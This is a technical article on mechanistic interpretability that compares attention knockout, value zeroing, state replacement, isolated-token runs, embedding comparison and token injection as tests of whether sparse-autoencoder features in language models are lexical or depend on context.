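# Attention knockout and cross-position ablation: testing whether a feature depends on context or on the current token

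## What the test asks and how a token is cut off from its context

Attention knockout and cross-position ablation are experimental techniques in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. They apply to language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. In attention knockout, a researcher blocks the links that carry information from one token's position to another's. In cross-position ablation, the researcher leaves the links open but overwrites what the model has computed at the other positions. With both techniques, the researcher runs the model on the same text with and without the intervention and compares the results.

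Attention knockout and cross-position ablation can help establish what an internal unit of a model responds to. A unit that becomes active at the word "gas" may be responding to that word in any context, to something earlier in the sentence, or to a combination such as "not gas". Reading sentences in which the unit is active seldom shows which, because words and their usual contexts occur together. Researchers therefore cut the word off from its context and measure how much of the activity remains. They can do this in several ways, and the activity may persist under one but not another.

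### How a decoder-only transformer computes

Most of the experiments concern decoder-only transformers, the design used in the GPT, Llama and Gemma models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector, the token's embedding, is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the last position into a score (a logit) for every possible next token.

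A layer makes two additions. If $x_i^{\ell}$ stands for the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network. The MLP receives only the vector at position $i$. It may transform the embedding of "gas" until the result no longer resembles it, but it has no access to any other position. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, rest attention knockout on exactly this fact: if something about an earlier token matters at a later position, it must have come through attention.

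Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For a single head, learned linear maps turn the stream at each position into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

with $Q$ and $K$ holding the queries and keys of all positions and $d_k$ the length of a key. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their sum, so the weights in a row add up to one and $o_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors. A further matrix maps $o_i$ back into the stream. Each entry $A_{ij}$ is an attention edge, through which position $i$ (the query) reads from position $j$ (the key). The mask $M$ holds zero for every permitted edge and minus infinity for every forbidden one. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, a forbidden edge gets no weight.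 A decoder-only model uses the mask to forbid all reading from later positions.

Because of this one-way rule, the first position can attend only to itself. Most models put a fixed start-of-text token there, so its state is the same whatever text follows. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) treats that position as a structural part of the architecture and leaves it unchanged in every intervention. For the same reason, "context" below means all tokens before the current one except the start-of-text token.

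Modern models normalise the residual stream before each block, so removing one component also changes the scale of the others in the block's input. In transformers, information moves between positions only through attention, but this isn't true of every language model. Mamba models instead carry information forward in a decaying hidden state, so *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) had to adapt knockout to them.

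### Features that depend on the token and features that depend on more

A feature, for present purposes, is a direction or learned unit in the model's activations that has a measurable activation at each token position. Features often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. For feature $k$, the SAE's encoder takes the vector $x_i$ and computes

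$$z_k = w_k \cdot x_i + b_k, \qquad f_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{if } z_k > \theta_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_k$ is the pre-activation, $f_k$ the activation and $\theta_k$ a threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAEs of this kind because pre-activations are often low but still positive where a feature should be inactive. A threshold removes these without shrinking the real activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopted the design for the Qwen3 models, with a separately learned threshold for each feature. TopK SAEs instead keep only the $K$ largest pre-activations at a position, so an intervention can turn a feature off merely by raising the pre-activations of other features.

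The encoder processes each position separately, so context can affect a feature's activation only through information that attention has already added to $x_i$, in this layer or an earlier one.

A lexical feature's activation depends only on the current token, even if early layers have transformed that token's embedding. A feature that responds equally to "gas" in "natural gas", "the gas bill" and "not gas" would be lexical. A compositional feature depends on a combination of the current token and context, or of several context tokens. For example, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found evidence that models build a vector for the phrase "not gas" that promotes liquids and solids. The word "gas" does not do this on its own, and "not" alone doesn't single out liquids and solids because it can go in front of anything.

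The test separates tokens rather than words, so earlier pieces of the same word count as context. If the tokeniser splits a long word into three pieces, a feature for that word needs the first two pieces to respond at the third. Such a feature counts as compositional here, although a linguist would call it lexical.

Estimates of how many features are lexical vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the twenty tokens that activate each feature most. To pass, a feature needed one complete word (with its variants) to fill at least 60% of those slots, and its second-strongest activation had to be at least 30% below its strongest. In GPT-2 Small, 364 of some 295,000 features passed, and 91% of those 364 were in the first layer. For SAEs from the same series, *Tokenized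 SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimated that between 35% and 45% of features mostly reconstruct common single tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top thirty tokens. That share was more than half for between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on model, layer and dataset.

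Statistics about which tokens activate a feature cannot show whether context matters, however strict the criteria. A feature for river banks might activate only on the token "bank" and so look perfectly lexical in these statistics, even though it does not activate on "bank" in a text about mortgages. Detecting this dependence requires varying the context or removing it.

### Four ways of taking the context away

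Attention knockout works on the scores. The researcher sets $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity for the chosen edges, usually in every head of the chosen layers, and lets the softmax do the rest. It does a little more than delete, though. The weights in the row must still add up to one, so if the blocked edges carried a total weight $m$, every surviving weight grows by the same factor:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1-m}$$

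*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) describes the same redistribution and adds a control that blocks edges from an unrelated token. Blocking these edges also redistributes attention, so if only blocking the edges of interest has an effect, redistribution alone is a less likely explanation, provided both sets of edges carried similar attention weight.

The natural way to test whether a feature depends on context is to let a position attend only to the first token and to itself. Zhou and colleagues call this Attention Sink ablation, and we will call it the first-plus-current mask. The value matrices and MLPs at the current position still work. The choice of layers matters because, if the mask covers only the layer where the researcher reads the feature, the position keeps any context that earlier layers brought in, and the feature may still be present as a result.

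*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposed value zeroing, which sets the value vector of a chosen token to zero but keeps its key and query. The attention scores stay the same, but the token contributes nothing to the head's output. The weights on the other tokens still add up to $1-m$, so the output is $1-m$ times a weighted average of their values. Within a single head, the output after masking therefore equals the output after zeroing divided by $1-m$.

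That relation is exact only in the first layer where the researcher intervenes. Once an edit has changed the residual stream, later layers compute different queries and keys, and so different attention weights. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a remedy for a related intervention, removing whole heads, in which all the attention weights are recorded from an unmodified run and then imposed on the run with the heads removed. The results were much the same with and without the recorded weights, but this may not hold for single features near their thresholds.

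The third method replaces the residual-stream states at the context positions, while the current position can still attend to them. The choice of replacement matters because even a vector of zeros is not neutral. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) points out that in standard attention, a position with a zero state is not equivalent to a masked one. In a head without bias terms, a zero state gives a zero key and therefore a score of zero. Since the exponential of zero is one, the position still receives a share of the attention.

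The usual alternative is an average over many texts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that, when removing heads, using mean values lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation. But if a researcher averages position by position and one text is longer than all the others, the average at its last position is that text's own state, so the ablation removes nothing there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* avoids this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest text. A researcher can also copy the states from a run on another text, which is called activation patching. The other text can be random or differ from the original in only one respect ("is gas" for "not gas").

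The last method, an isolated-token run, shortens the input to the start-of-text token and the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm use the activation from this run as the context-free version of the token. In a decoder-only model, this is very close to applying a first-plus-current mask over all layers up to the feature. The first token's state is the same in both cases, and the current position attends only to the first token and itself, so the calculation is identical except that the current token is now in second position. The results can still differ because many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

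*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues against ablating token representations at the input, because the edit changes the queries and keys, and with them the attention distribution, so the comparison no longer concerns the original computation. The paper tested encoder models such as BERT, in which every token attends to every other. The objection is weaker when a decoder is run on the current token alone, since that test is meant to show what happens without context. It still applies when deleting one of ten context words changes how the other nine attend to each other.

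### One feature, several verdicts

We can compare the methods by activation kept, which is a feature's activation after an intervention divided by its activation before. A value of 100% means that the activation is unchanged, 0% means that the feature is no longer active, and anything above 100% means that the context had been suppressing it. Researchers who average over many positions have to say how, because the method can change the result. For example, if a feature drops from 10 to 0 at one position and stays at 1 at another, the mean of the two ratios is 50%, but the summed activation falls to about 9% of its original value.

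Now take a feature that sits right after a single attention head. At the current position, the head puts weight 0.6 on the first token, 0.1 on the current token and 0.3 on a context token. Their values, projected on the feature's direction, are 0, 2 and 4. The residual stream already contains 0.75 from the current token itself, and the feature fires above a threshold of 1.0. On the full input the pre-activation is

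$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.75 = 2.15$$

Masking the context token removes a weight of 0.3, so the current token's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. The head now contributes 0.29, which brings the total to 1.04, and the feature fires. If the researcher zeroes the context token's value instead, the current token's weight stays at 0.1, the head contributes 0.2 and the total is 0.95, so the feature does not fire.

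Replacing the state needs further assumptions. For the zero vector, we assume the current token's score is 0, which together with the given weights fixes the other two scores. The zeroed position then gets a weight of 0.125, and the total exactly equals the threshold. For the other donors, we assume that the weights stay the same and that the donor's value projects as 1 (an average state) or −1 (a state that counts against the feature).

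| Intervention on the context token | Weights on first, current, context | Context value | Pre-activation | Activation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 4 | 2.15 | 100% |
| Score masking | 0.86, 0.14, 0 | none | 1.04 | 48% |
| Value zeroing | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0 | 0.95 | 0% |
| State replaced by zeros | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| State replaced by an average | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 1 | 1.25 | 58% |
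| State replaced by an opposed donor | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | −1 | 0.65 | 0% |
| Input shortened (position effects ignored) | 0.86, 0.14, absent | none | 1.04 | 48% |

A researcher who only masks would report that the current token is enough to make the feature fire, and one who only zeroes values would report that it is not. Neither would have made a mistake. The two pre-activations differ by less than 0.09, about 4% of the original value, but the threshold turns this small difference into 48% of the original activation under masking and zero when values are zeroed. Reporting pre-activations next to activations takes little extra work and would show that the feature is close to its threshold.

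The example deliberately uses a feature close to its threshold, and for a feature far above or below it all seven rows might agree. The effect of renormalisation also depends on how much attention the head gave to context. Zhou and colleagues measured the total weight that the last token of a prompt gives to the first token and itself, and across six models the average lay between 64% and 80%. A head with such a split would multiply its surviving weights by between 1.25 and 1.6 under the mask. Individual heads can be far from the average, and one with 95% of its attention on context would multiply the current token's contribution by twenty. Value zeroing has the opposite problem, because it leaves this head with a twentieth of its usual total weight, and later layers may rarely have received such an output in training.

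*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares masking, zeroing and replacement in a model that controls a robot in simulated household tasks. The model plans fifty actions at a time, and the edits were applied to the first and last of the fifty action tokens. Over 250 paired episodes with a baseline success rate of 45.2%, masking changed success by +3.2 percentage points and zeroing by +2.8, neither distinguishable from no effect. Replacing the direction of the two tokens' values with that from another observation lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on which of three donors was used. Masking and zeroing unsurprisingly gave similar results, because the two tokens together held only 5.4% of the attention on action tokens, which left little to redistribute. The policy tolerated missing values better than wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that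 the edits test different things. They measured task success, not feature activation, but the same should hold for feature activation because the arithmetic is the same.

### Necessary context and a sufficient token

Context is necessary for a feature's activation at a position if the activation disappears without it. The current token is sufficient if it produces the activation by itself. If a researcher removes the entire context at once and the feature stops activating, the context was necessary and the token was not sufficient. People tend to read too much into the result when the feature stays active.

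A feature that marks French text might fire at "bonjour" with or without context. Masking the context would then leave close to 100% of the activation, and the feature would look lexical. But suppose the feature also fires at "table" in the middle of a French paragraph and not at "table" alone. Then either the token or the context can be enough to activate it, so the token does not determine the activation. The mask on "bonjour" shows that the token is sufficient there, but not whether the context would also have been sufficient. Testing that requires the opposite experiment, which keeps the context and changes the current token. If the feature fires in both experiments, the two sources are redundant, and if it fires in neither, it needs the combination.

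Activation kept divides by the feature's original activation, so researchers can compute it only at positions where the feature was active. This can hide a dependence on context. For example, if a feature fires at "gas" unless "not" comes before it, removing the context changes nothing wherever the feature is active, and the average is 100%. The dependence shows up only where the feature was silent and cutting off "not" would switch it on. A fair test for a lexical feature therefore includes occurrences of the token at which the feature did not fire.

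Blocking only some edges can show that a model needs them, but showing that a state is sufficient takes a different test. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran both tests on a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one fine-tuned version of the model still chose the option with the right name in 67% of 320 test cases. Blocking the edges from each option's marker token to its name in layers 14 to 17 (of 28) reduced this to 16%, while accuracy on the unswapped questions stayed at 90%. The model therefore needed those edges to make the mistake of following the name. They then copied the marker tokens' states from the unswapped run into the swapped one, which undid the effect of the swap from layer 16 on. This is evidence of sufficiency, but for the states at the marker tokens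 rather than the edges between tokens.

Versions of the model trained with randomised names seldom made the mistake, but the names still influenced their decisions. When Khan and colleagues blocked the edges to the descriptions, the error rate went back up to 56–58%, because the descriptions had been overriding the effect of the names. Similarly, if a feature keeps its activation when a researcher blocks one route from the context, that route may still carry information that would affect the feature if a stronger signal were removed.

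## Running the token alone, and what a missing match with its embedding means

The simplest way to remove a token's context is an isolated-token run, in which the input holds only the start-of-text token and the token of interest. This requires no change to the attention mechanism and no choice of replacement states. Covering the whole vocabulary takes one run per token, or about 50,000 runs for GPT-2 and 256,000 for Gemma 2B. The start-of-text token is needed because otherwise the token of interest would move to the first position, where many models produce unusually large activations.

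### A mask over every layer gives the same state

Suppose a text has the start-of-text token at position 0 and "gas" at position 40. A researcher can run the whole text with a first-plus-current mask at position 40 in every layer up to the feature, or run the two tokens alone with the position number of "gas" set to 40. Most implementations accept position numbers as a separate input. Both runs produce the same state at "gas". We can show this layer by layer, writing $t$ for the current position.

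1. Before the first layer, position $t$ holds the embedding of "gas" and, in models such as GPT-2, a learned vector for position $t$. The token and the position number are the same in both runs, so the starting states are equal.
2. The state of the start-of-text token never depends on later text, so it is the same in both runs after every layer.
3. Now suppose that the states at positions 0 and $t$ are equal in the two runs after layer $\ell-1$. In layer $\ell$, each head at position $t$ has only two permitted edges, with scores $s_{t0}$ and $s_{tt}$, so its weights are

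$$A_{t0} = \frac{e^{s_{t0}}}{e^{s_{t0}} + e^{s_{tt}}}, \qquad A_{tt} = \frac{e^{s_{tt}}}{e^{s_{t0}} + e^{s_{tt}}}$$

4. The scores depend only on the two states and their position numbers, so the weights are equal in both runs. The value vectors are equal too, and so are the outputs of the heads and of the MLP. The states therefore agree after layer $\ell$, and the same argument applies to the next layer, up to the one where the researcher reads the feature.

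The argument fails if the mask leaves out even one layer below the feature.

The masked activation therefore depends only on the token and its position number. The feature has the same activation under the mask whether "natural" or "not" comes before "gas". If two occurrences of "gas" at the same position in different texts differ in activation kept, the difference comes entirely from the unmasked runs. Isolated-token runs also give a prediction for occurrences where the feature was inactive, which activation kept has to exclude.

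A researcher can also apply the mask at every position of a text at once. Each position still attends only to the first token and itself, so one pass over 500 tokens replaces 499 isolated runs and keeps every token at its real position.

Researchers often don't set the position numbers and leave the token at position 1. In GPT-2, this changes the input vector. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, it directly changes only the current token's attention score to the first token, because the current token's distance to itself is always zero. Gemma 2's layers alternate between full attention and attention within a local window. In the local layers, a late position in a long text may be unable to attend to the first token, whereas the current token in a two-token input always can. Running a sample of tokens at several position numbers would show whether these differences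 affect a given feature.

Equal states normally give equal feature activations, but BatchTopK SAEs can be an exception. They keep the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of positions, so a feature's activation may depend on what else is in the batch. A researcher comparing a batch of isolated tokens with a batch of ordinary text should use a fixed threshold for both.

### What single tokens predict in GPT-2

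Dooms and Wilhelm ran each token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary on its own through a published series of SAEs. In the SAE for layer 8, 76% of the features activated on at least one isolated token. They also used these runs to predict which tokens would activate each feature. Among the 76%, the prediction matched the top token for 39% of features and at least one token for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of all features in the SAE.

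The 76% figure counts any feature that activates on at least one of some 50,000 tokens run alone, so it does not estimate how many features are lexical. That one token may have little to do with what activates the feature in ordinary text. Dooms and Wilhelm themselves recommend a minimum activation, since a weak activation usually means that the feature's encoder direction and the state are poorly aligned. A feature can also activate strongly on an isolated token and still respond to context elsewhere. The prediction figures are more informative because they compare the isolated runs with the feature's behaviour, but matching the top token does not establish that the activation is equally strong with and without context.

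The other 24% of features did not activate on any isolated token. Some of them need only a little context, such as the first half of a word that the tokeniser splits in two. Others seem to need more, since a minority of the features in layer 8 did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. These features looked more semantic on manual inspection.

Dooms and Wilhelm also labelled the first 21 features of the layer-8 SAE by hand. They described 13 as responding to one token or a small set of tokens, such as "told", or "recipe" and "recipes". Another responds to whatever token follows "sorry" or "apologize". Running tokens in isolation should reveal the "told" feature but not the "sorry" feature, because the token that follows "sorry" can be almost anything.

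One study measured how much context a feature needs by taking the text that activates it most and running only the last token, then the last two, and so on. It recorded how many tokens it took for the activation to become positive and to reach 90% of its maximum. At layer 5, short endings were enough to make every feature positive, while features at layer 10 more often needed longer ones. Unlike running the token alone, this procedure distinguishes a feature that needs one preceding token from one that needs ten. It does not show which of the ten matter, and it covers only the text in which the feature was strongest.

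They made a similar comparison for whole states. In GPT-2 small, states computed from only the last few tokens were close to the full states, and using the last three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation at every layer. They then compared the state at the last position of 38,000 prompts with the isolated-token states for the vocabulary. In more than 20% of cases, the nearest isolated-token state belonged to the prompt's own last token or to one that differed from it only in capitals or spaces. This held at every layer, including the last, and even in Gemma 2B, which has a much larger vocabulary.

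So states throughout the network strongly reflect the current token, but this does not mean that most features ignore context. Cosine similarity compares the directions of whole vectors, and a feature may depend on only a small part of the vector. If a full state has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the isolated-token state, its component at right angles to the isolated state is still 31% of the full state's length, which is large enough for context to switch several features on or off.

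### Removing the token from the features

If so much of the state is predictable from the token, an SAE spends many of its features on reconstructing it. Dooms and Wilhelm tried to prevent this by adding a table with one vector for each vocabulary item. Their tokenized SAE reconstructs the state as

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x_t) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(v_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the current token, $f(x_t)$ holds the feature activations and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ turns them back into a vector. The table starts from the isolated-token states, scaled down by half in most of their experiments, and then changes during training. It affects only the reconstruction. The encoder still receives the full state $x_t$, token included.

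On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the tokenized SAE matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features. It also helped in the larger Pythia-1.4B (2023). At layer 12, replacing the state with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the tokenized version. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. The Pythia SAEs were trained only briefly, so the size of the advantage could change with longer training.

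The effect on the features was larger than the effect on reconstruction. In the tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5% of features activated strongly on any isolated token. The language model and layer were the same, so the share of lexical features depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. An estimate from one SAE therefore does not carry over to the model as a whole.

### Scanning the vocabulary in short templates

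More recent work uses isolated tokens to help explain what features mean. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that collects evidence about an SAE feature, writes a description and revises it. To find out what activates a feature, the agent can insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template. One template contains only the start-of-text token and the candidate token, so it is an ordinary isolated-token run. Another puts "The" before the candidate, which adds context, so a feature that needs an article and a noun could activate without being lexical.

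The researchers tested this on 100 features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B (2024), 20 from each of five layers. They scored each description by having a language model write prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. Descriptions based on isolated tokens initially scored 72.7%, compared with 82.1% for descriptions based on examples from a large body of text. After revision, the scores rose to 88.5% and 91.4%, respectively.

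Isolated tokens therefore give a useful first idea of what a feature responds to, at least in this sample. The initial gap of 9.4 points is consistent with some features needing context. The smaller gap after revision doesn't show that these features are lexical, because the agent could change the templates and add surrounding words. A description can also score well and still be incomplete, for example if it names the right tokens but omits a context that suppresses the feature. Liu and colleagues wanted good descriptions at low cost. To support a claim about context dependence, they would have needed to compare activations on the same tokens with and without their original context.

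### Comparing a feature with the embeddings

Researchers can also look for lexical features without running the model, by taking the dot product of a feature's encoder direction $w_k$ with the embedding $e_v$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the product is far higher for a few related tokens than for the rest, the feature probably responds to those tokens.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) applied this test to SAEs for two 2024 model families, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A feature passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. They set the cutoffs at the median values of a chosen early layer, so the pass rates are useful for comparing layers but not for estimating how many features are lexical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pass rate was very high in the first layers and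 negligible after the first third of the network. In Gemma 2, it was high at the start, fell towards the middle and rose again at the end.

It is tempting to read the decline in Llama as the point where features become compositional. The test can't support that conclusion. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the feature's pre-activation is a sum as well:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot e_{v_t} + \sum_{\ell} w_k \cdot a_t^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell} w_k \cdot m_t^{\ell} + b_k$$

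with $a$ for the attention outputs and $m$ for the MLP outputs up to the SAE's layer. (A model with learned position vectors has one further term.) The embedding test measures only the first term. When it is close to zero for every token, the activation must come from what the layers added. If the MLPs have recoded the token into a direction unlike its embedding, the feature may still be responding to the token alone. Geva and colleagues' work on factual recall gives reason to expect this, as they found that early MLPs enrich the representation of a sentence's subject.

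Take two invented features that are both active at "gas" in "natural gas". Both have a bias of zero and a threshold of 1.0.

| Feature and input | Embedding | Attention | MLPs | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, "natural gas" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Feature A, "gas" alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Feature B, "natural gas" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Feature B, "gas" alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

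The embedding of "gas" contributes 0.1 to both features, so the test finds no match for either. In the isolated-token run, feature A keeps 97% of its activation, so the MLPs have recoded the token. Feature B falls below its threshold. It needs "natural", although most of its pre-activation comes from the MLPs and very little directly from attention. Attention's small contribution changed what the MLPs computed. Because both features depend on the MLPs, removing the MLPs in the full text would eliminate both features and couldn't separate recoding from context.

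If a feature matches no embedding, the model may have recoded the token, or the feature may depend on context. Running the token alone distinguishes these cases. If the feature is as active on the isolated token as in the text, the model has recoded the token. If the activation disappears, the feature needs context, unless the change of position caused the loss. When the isolated run shows recoding, researchers can remove individual MLPs in that run to find where it happens. Attention may also contribute, because even in isolation each head applies its value matrix to the current token and the first token.

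Dooms and Wilhelm avoided most of this problem with a version of the embedding test that compares each encoder direction with the isolated-token states at the SAE's own layer. These states already include whatever the earlier layers do to the token, so recoding by those layers no longer causes a missed match. By this measure, the features of an ordinary SAE were much more similar to single tokens than those of a tokenized SAE. The similarity leaves out the feature's bias and threshold, so the final check is whether the feature activates.

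### When a match is also misleading

The rise at the end of Gemma 2 shows that a match can also mislead. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, and in its SAEs a feature's encoder direction is usually close to its decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction. If a late feature activates at "New" and makes "York" more likely, its decoder direction will resemble the vector for "York", and its encoder direction probably will too. The embedding test then links the feature to "York", even though it activates one token earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input and output matrices, the late rise appears only when Liu and Deng compare decoder directions with the output matrix.

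Liu and Deng tested the output side by removing features and measuring the change in the score of the associated token. They point out that this test doesn't suit the input side, because it shows what an active feature does, not what activates it. Their claims about input tokens therefore rest on the geometry. A language model agreed well with their pass or fail decisions (mean Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it judged whether the listed tokens belonged together, not whether they activated the feature.

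Cho and colleagues made a partial check of that kind. They selected 2,872 features of Llama-3.1-8B whose decoder directions matched a token embedding. Each feature activated on its matched token at least once in 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens, so the matches are unlikely to be accidental. But the test is weak, because a feature could pass by activating once in about half a million positions, and context may well have determined when it did.

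Whether a feature matches a token embedding also depends on how the SAE was trained. *VASAE* (2026) adds a training term that keeps each feature close to a token embedding. The resulting SAE reconstructed the states about as well as a standard one, and its features were strongly aligned with tokens in GPT-2 small and in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. If training can produce this alignment with so little loss in reconstruction, its absence in an ordinary SAE is weak evidence about the model. Its presence is also weak evidence, and *VASAE* presents the result as geometric alignment, without a causal claim about the token names.

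The first layer of GPT-2 small shows how poorly these criteria measure dependence on context. Cho and colleagues looked for features dominated by a single word, using the activation criteria described earlier, and found that 1.35% of the features in layer 0 passed. The SAEs in this series take the residual stream as it enters each layer, so the SAE for layer 0 receives only token and position vectors, before any attention. None of its 24,576 features can depend on context, yet nearly 99% fail the test because they respond to several words, to fragments of words, or too evenly across tokens.

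The features change abruptly between layer 0 and layer 1. Cho and colleagues found that 86.8% of layer-0 features had no match in layer 1 (a cosine similarity of at least 0.3). From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16% had no match. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 82.8% and 51.9%, and later layers stayed below 5%. We would expect this if the first layer recodes tokens into new directions, but the evidence is indirect because the first layer contains attention as well as an MLP, and each layer has its own separately trained SAE. Running isolated tokens through the first layer, with and without its MLP, would show how much of the change comes from recoding.

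### Putting the token into other text

Token injection is the opposite of an isolated-token run: the researcher puts the token into text where the feature is normally inactive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* used it to test features that other methods would have labelled as representing reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the paper chose the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary text. It then inserted the tokens that activated each feature most into ordinary 64-token passages.

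They put three tokens at the start of a passage, spread them through it, or used them to replace random words. They also inserted two-token and three-token sequences, and tokens together with the words that often precede them. They recorded the highest activation at any position in each passage and expressed the change as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. They classified each feature by its strongest result across all these strategies.

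Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to injection, depending on the combination, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct (2025) at layer 22, with reasoning traces from mathematics problems, 45 of the 100 features responded and 23 showed a large effect (d of 0.8 or more). For Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, also at layer 22, 90 responded and 63 showed a large effect. Many of the supposed reasoning features thus respond to words that are common in reasoning traces, even when no reasoning is present.

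This is good evidence against the label "reasoning feature", which the experiment was meant to test. It is weaker evidence that the features are lexical. The highest activation in a passage may occur at a later position that has received information from the inserted token through attention. This cannot happen when the token is run alone, because there is no later position. Injection also leaves the rest of the passage in place, so it can't show that the token is sufficient without context. The surrounding prose might supply something the feature needs, such as the fact that the text is in English. Some insertions also contained context in the sense used here, because they were multi-token sequences or tokens with their usual predecessors.

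Running the token alone also lets the researcher calculate what fraction of the original activation remains, by dividing the feature's activation on the isolated token by its activation in the original text. Comparing activations in other text with and without the token can miss a large drop. Suppose a feature reaches 10 on "wait" in a reasoning trace and 1 on "wait" in a recipe. If its activations in recipes are otherwise near zero and vary little, the rise to 1 could count as a large effect, even though 90% of the original activation is gone.

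A feature that did not respond to injection could still be lexical. If an ordinary passage already contains a token that activates the feature strongly, adding a token that activates it less won't change the maximum. The authors investigated 248 of these features, using a language model to write counterexamples. None met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". The authors treat such phrases as superficial cues, which is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but a feature that needs the whole phrase is compositional in the sense used here. Ruling out that a feature represents reasoning therefore doesn't show that the current token determines its activation.

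One advantage of injection is that it tests the token in many realistic contexts. An isolated-token run may show that "wait" alone is enough to activate the feature without revealing that most contexts suppress that activation. A researcher could combine the two methods by injecting the token, reading the feature only at the token's position, and comparing the result with the isolated-token run. Similar activations across many unrelated passages would be strong evidence that the feature is lexical.

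### How much single-token features reveal about the model

A feature that responds to a single token may still matter to the model. When Cho and colleagues removed features aligned with single tokens, the model's score for the corresponding token fell significantly more than when they removed control features in 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE. Removing the features in late layers affected the output directly, while removing them in early layers mainly disrupted the layers that followed. These results measure what the features do after they activate, so they don't show whether the features needed context to activate.

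A network that has learned nothing can also yield features of this kind. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models (2023) whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote explanations for the features, and in many settings these explanations predicted activations about as well as those for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding. If a token always has the same embedding, even a random network carries enough information about it for an SAE to find token features.

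Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, while features in random models remained concentrated on a few tokens. This is consistent with trained models building features from more than the current token. However, a feature that activates on many tokens need not depend on context, since a lexical feature could respond equally to the names of all fruits. High explanation scores don't help much here either, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same scores for SAEs on trained models when parts of the SAEs are fixed at random values.

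Tests based on reading text have the same limitation when used to find abstract features. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random features from a standard SAE for layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strong examples shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain, and only 17.2% of the features qualified. These features are natural candidates for context dependence, but the researchers judged them from the text without removing any context.

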